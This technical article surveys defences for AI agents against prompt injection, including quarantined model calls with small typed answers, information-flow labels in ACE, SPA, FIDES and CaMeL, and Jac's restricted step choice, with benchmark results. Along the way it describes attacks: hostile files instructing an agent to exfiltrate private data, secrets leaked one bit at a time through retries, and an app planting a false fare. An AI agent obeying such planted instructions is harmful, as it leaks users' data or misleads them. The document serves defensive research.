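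One bit can still do a lot of damage if, for example, the plan pays an invoice whenever a model answers "yes" to "Is this invoice genuine?" A 200-token poem can carry 3,300 bits and do no harm if the plan only shows it to the user. The number of bits limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, but a reviewer has to read the rest of the plan to find out how bad the worst one is.

Small answers can also reveal a whole secret when a program repeats a question. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak of this kind in CaMeL. CaMeL's security policy can block or allow an attempt depending on a secret, and the outcome reveals one bit. CaMeL runs inside an ordinary retry loop that its security checks don't cover, so an attacker who can keep triggering retries could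 extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

The count must also include everything that leaves the node. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) considers a runtime that checks each requested tool call against a list of permitted kinds and refuses the rest. With ten permitted kinds there are eleven possible outcomes, counting refusal, so the bound is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits per request. This bound covers only the kind of call. If one of the ten is sending an email, its text can carry thousands of bits more.

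### Small answers from untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a pattern that keeps untrusted documents apart and accepts only a small answer about each. They call it map-reduce, after a method for splitting large computations among many machines. In their example, a user asks an agent to find the files with this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads all the files, a hostile file can instruct it to collect other private files and send them to the attacker.

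In the map step, the program instead starts a separate model call for each file. Each call has no tools and returns only whether its file contains an invoice. In the reduce step, the program gathers the files marked "yes", and another model writes and sends the email. An attacker who writes one of the files can get it sent to accounting, but could also have done that by putting a real invoice in it. The file can't change the answer about any other file, because no other call reads it.

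This protection would fail if the model that writes the email also read the selected files, because an attacker could write a file that gets selected as an invoice and contains instructions for that model. The program should therefore attach the files without showing them to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest replacing the model in the reduce step with a calculation whose result a few false answers can't change much.

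*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests small answers on harder tasks, where a model with tools needs to know something about the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. In one example, a shopping agent never sees the product reviews. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 for support of the product and for relevance, and the agent sees the median of each score. The two scores have 121 possible combinations, so one review can carry at most log₂ 121 ≈ 6.9 bits, and a single extreme score among many barely moves the median.

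| Agent | Tasks completed: unprotected | Tasks completed: protected | Attacks that succeeded: unprotected | Attacks that succeeded: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Protection did not measurably reduce performance on the first two tasks, where a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the agent needs. Bug reports are harder to reduce to a few values, and the quarantined model could pass on the bug type and the files and line numbers to look at, but not the reporter's explanation of what was going wrong. The agent that made the repair worked without that explanation and fixed about a third fewer bugs.

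Jacob and colleagues justify their list of types by arguing that a number can't contain an instruction. This argument differs from the counting bound, because a whole number with no maximum can carry any amount of information. They limit the length of lists so that attackers can't encode messages in them, and a range such as 0 to 10 does the same for a number. They also acknowledge that false information still gets through. For example, a competitor can lower a product's median score by writing twenty bad reviews that contain no hidden instructions.

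### Checking where data can go before the run

A program can also check which outputs reach which nodes before anything runs. *ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a system that does this. They assume that any installed third-party app, including its description, may be malicious.

ACE's planner therefore receives only the user's request. For a request to email a file, it defines two "abstract apps", a file reader and an email sender, and writes a short program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python that is easier to analyse. A separate model then matches each abstract app with an installed one. It evaluates each pair separately, so a malicious description can't make it exclude a competing app. However, an app can still be chosen because its own description claims it is suitable.

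Before the run, ordinary code checks the plan against rules about information. Each piece of data has a label, such as "financial", and each app has a clearance. An app may receive data only if its clearance covers the labels of everything that went into that data. If a plan loads bank details and passes them to an email app with clearance only for personal data, ACE rejects the plan. The checker also finds leaks that take several steps to appear, as in this example:

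```
a = ""
for i in range(4):
    network_send(a)
    a = load_bank_details()
```

The first round of the loop sends an empty string, and the second sends the bank details. ACE's checker repeats its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing, so it finds the problem without running the code. It also treats a value set inside a branch as depending on the branch's condition, and checks both branches. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL can miss this dependence because it updates labels during the run, and only on the branch that the run takes. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only on a branch for low balances. If the balance is high, that branch never runs, so the mark keeps its public label even though it reveals something about the balance.

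During the run, each app works in its own isolated container with only the permissions it needs. Apps can't contact one another directly. A trusted program passes data between them and checks that each output has the expected type.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 attacks from a benchmark called InjecAgent, and none caused the attacker's app to run. The system called the app that the task required in 84% of cases with GPT-4o and 61% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these figures don't measure whether the answers were right. On a benchmark that checks answers, ACE with GPT-4.1 solved 80–95% of the tasks in each of three groups, in 12 to 21 seconds and for $0.01 to $0.27 per request. The main results include no scores for an unprotected agent, so they don't show how the protection affects the number of tasks solved. Li and colleagues say they can't formally guarantee that the privacy rules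 hold, because Python's behaviour is too complex for them to prove that the checker catches every leak.

### Values an attacker chose, and values saved for later

ACE's rules mainly keep private data from reaching the wrong app. They don't address a planned payment to an account number that an attacker supplied. ACE also doesn't handle a series of requests, where a malicious value saved on Monday may become part of a payment on Tuesday. *SPA* deals with both problems.

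SPA's planner runs once per request and writes a plan from six kinds of step: retrieving a saved result, calling a tool, calling a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Each value has a confidentiality label C and an integrity label I, which records how far the system trusts its source. A value made from several others is as confidential as the most confidential of them and as trusted as the least trusted. A tool call passes the check only if

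```
C(inputs) ⊑ C_max(tool)    and    I_min(tool) ⊑ I(inputs)
```

where ⊑ means "is no higher than". The first condition keeps confidential data from tools that may not receive it, and the second keeps untrusted data from tools that require trusted inputs. The quarantined model's output keeps the labels of its inputs, so a summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted. Every step inside a branch or loop also takes on the labels of the data that controls it. This would block a payment on a branch chosen by an untrusted screen, which branch steering relies on.

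Suppose the user asks SPA on Monday to find an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA saves the invoice with its labels. On Tuesday, the planner receives a description of the saved invoice but not its contents, so instructions hidden in the invoice can't influence the new plan. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects the plan because the account number comes from an untrusted document. It rejects the plan even if the invoice is genuine, because the labels record only where the number came from.

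This strictness reduces the share of tasks the agent completes. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there is no attack and the share of attacks that succeeded, both measured with the small model GPT-5.4 nano. The multi-request tasks are AgentDojo tasks split into two to five requests each. In the last two rows, the planner invents its tools, as in ACE.

| Version of SPA | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | Multi-request: tasks | Multi-request: attacks |
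|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning first, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Invented tools, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented tools and label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, planning first left only 4 successful attacks in 949 attempts. Adding the label checks stopped those 4, but the share of tasks completed fell by 24 percentage points. About 53% of runs ended because the plan failed the check. These attacks mostly plant instructions, which planning first already handles well, so the results give little indication of how often the label checks would stop a false account number or a value saved for a later request.

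Inventing tools hurt performance even more, because SPA couldn't match an invented tool to an installed one in about three-quarters of those runs. ACE did much better with this method, but on different tasks and with larger models.

When the necessary item had been saved during an earlier request without being shown to the planner, later plans retrieved it 90% of the time with label checks and 95% without them.

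Finer rules might recover some of the lost tasks. SPA applies one trust requirement to all of a tool's inputs. If its email tool required trusted inputs, SPA would reject the three-line calendar program, since outsiders can write calendar entries. FIDES can instead require a trusted recipient and allow an untrusted message, which would let that program run.

Garby and colleagues' results also suggest that strict checks needn't always reduce task completion so much. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed half as many tasks with its policy checks on. Their own agent, which always runs its checks, did about as well as CaMeL without them and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In their language, a program must use an explicit `endorse` command to treat an untrusted value as trusted, so a reviewer can find every exception. They consider FIDES's allowance for small answers harder to audit,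 because a permitted "yes" looks the same whether it is harmless or a leak. Costa and colleagues left that allowance off when they evaluated FIDES.

### Choosing only among listed steps

Some tasks need a model to choose the next step. Jac, a programming language based on Python, restricts that choice to steps the program lists. Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native by Design*, illustrate it with an agent that repairs software by planning, exploring the code, editing it and running tests. After the tests, a model decides whether to edit again or finish:

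```
targets = [-->];
visit targets by llm(select=1);
```

The first line collects the steps that the graph connects to the current one. The second prompts a model to choose at most one of them. The runtime labels each step, matches the labels in the model's reply to the list, and ignores any that aren't on it.

Dantanarayana and colleagues state the resulting guarantee as a containment proposition. Under it, the runtime schedules only steps from the candidate list, with no duplicates and no more steps than the limit on choices allows. The proposition also covers model calls inside a step: the runtime runs only tools on that call's list, and a successful call returns a value of the declared type. They note that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

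If a model returns only unknown labels, the runtime adds no step, and the run ends if no other step is waiting. After the tests, the model can therefore cause another edit, start the finishing step or end the run without it. It could also choose to finish even though the tests had failed. Where ordinary code can read the test result, an `if` statement would take that decision away from the model entirely.

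The guarantee doesn't restrict what a permitted tool does with permitted arguments. For example, a model in the editing step may be unable to send email but still able to write a security hole into a file.

On five applications, each tested with three models, the Jac versions scored between 3.2 points lower and 4.4 points higher than versions written with OpenAI's standard programming library. The library versions needed 1.8 to 8.7 times as much code for the AI parts. So moving the routing into the language reduced task quality only slightly, if at all. Both versions followed the same workflow, so the comparison doesn't show what an agent loses when it is restricted to listed steps. The experiments also didn't measure resistance to attacks separately.

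### What a reviewer should be able to read at each node

To judge how much a node leaves open, a reviewer needs to know its prompt, inputs, tools and output type, and where its output goes. The formatting node in the calendar program is easy to assess. Its prompt is "format this data", its input is a schedule that outsiders can write to, it has no tools, and it returns free text that becomes the body of an email to John.

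Agent nodes are often harder to read. A script in Claude Code shows each agent's prompt and any schema, but most of the agent's permissions come from the session. Permissions can also change during a run, such as when a fence withdraws a tool or COBRA moves to another branch.

| What to read | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether it is constant or includes earlier outputs | Whether it asks the right question |
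| Inputs | Which sources they come from, and those sources' labels | Whether the labels are right |
| Tools | Whether each call is on the permitted list | Whether the node needs those tools, and what they could do with harmful arguments |
| Output type | Whether the reply fits, and how many replies are possible | Whether the answer is true |
| Where the output goes | Every later argument, prompt, branch and loop that depends on it | Whether the worst permitted result is acceptable |

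Programs can do some of these checks exhaustively. Metere proposes analysing a script's source code to find every kind of effect it could have, then comparing these with a declared list. With ten permitted kinds of call and one symbol for anything else, there are 11^8 ≈ 214 million possible sequences of eight calls, few enough for a computer to examine them all. Examining these sequences covers the kinds of call and their order, but not every text a call might contain.

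These checks depend on the rules being right. If someone labels a public web form as a trusted source, SPA will let its contents reach a payment tool. A type check also won't catch a plan that swaps two inputs of the same type, like the inverted division in the market-cap example.

A false answer of the right type can pass every check in the middle column. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a user asks for the fares of two taxi companies, and one company's app returns an instruction to report a higher price for its competitor. ACE requires a number, so it reports a type error for that app and shows the competitor's real fare. If the app had instead returned a false number for its own fare, the plan, the permissions and the type would all have been correct, and the user would have seen the wrong price.
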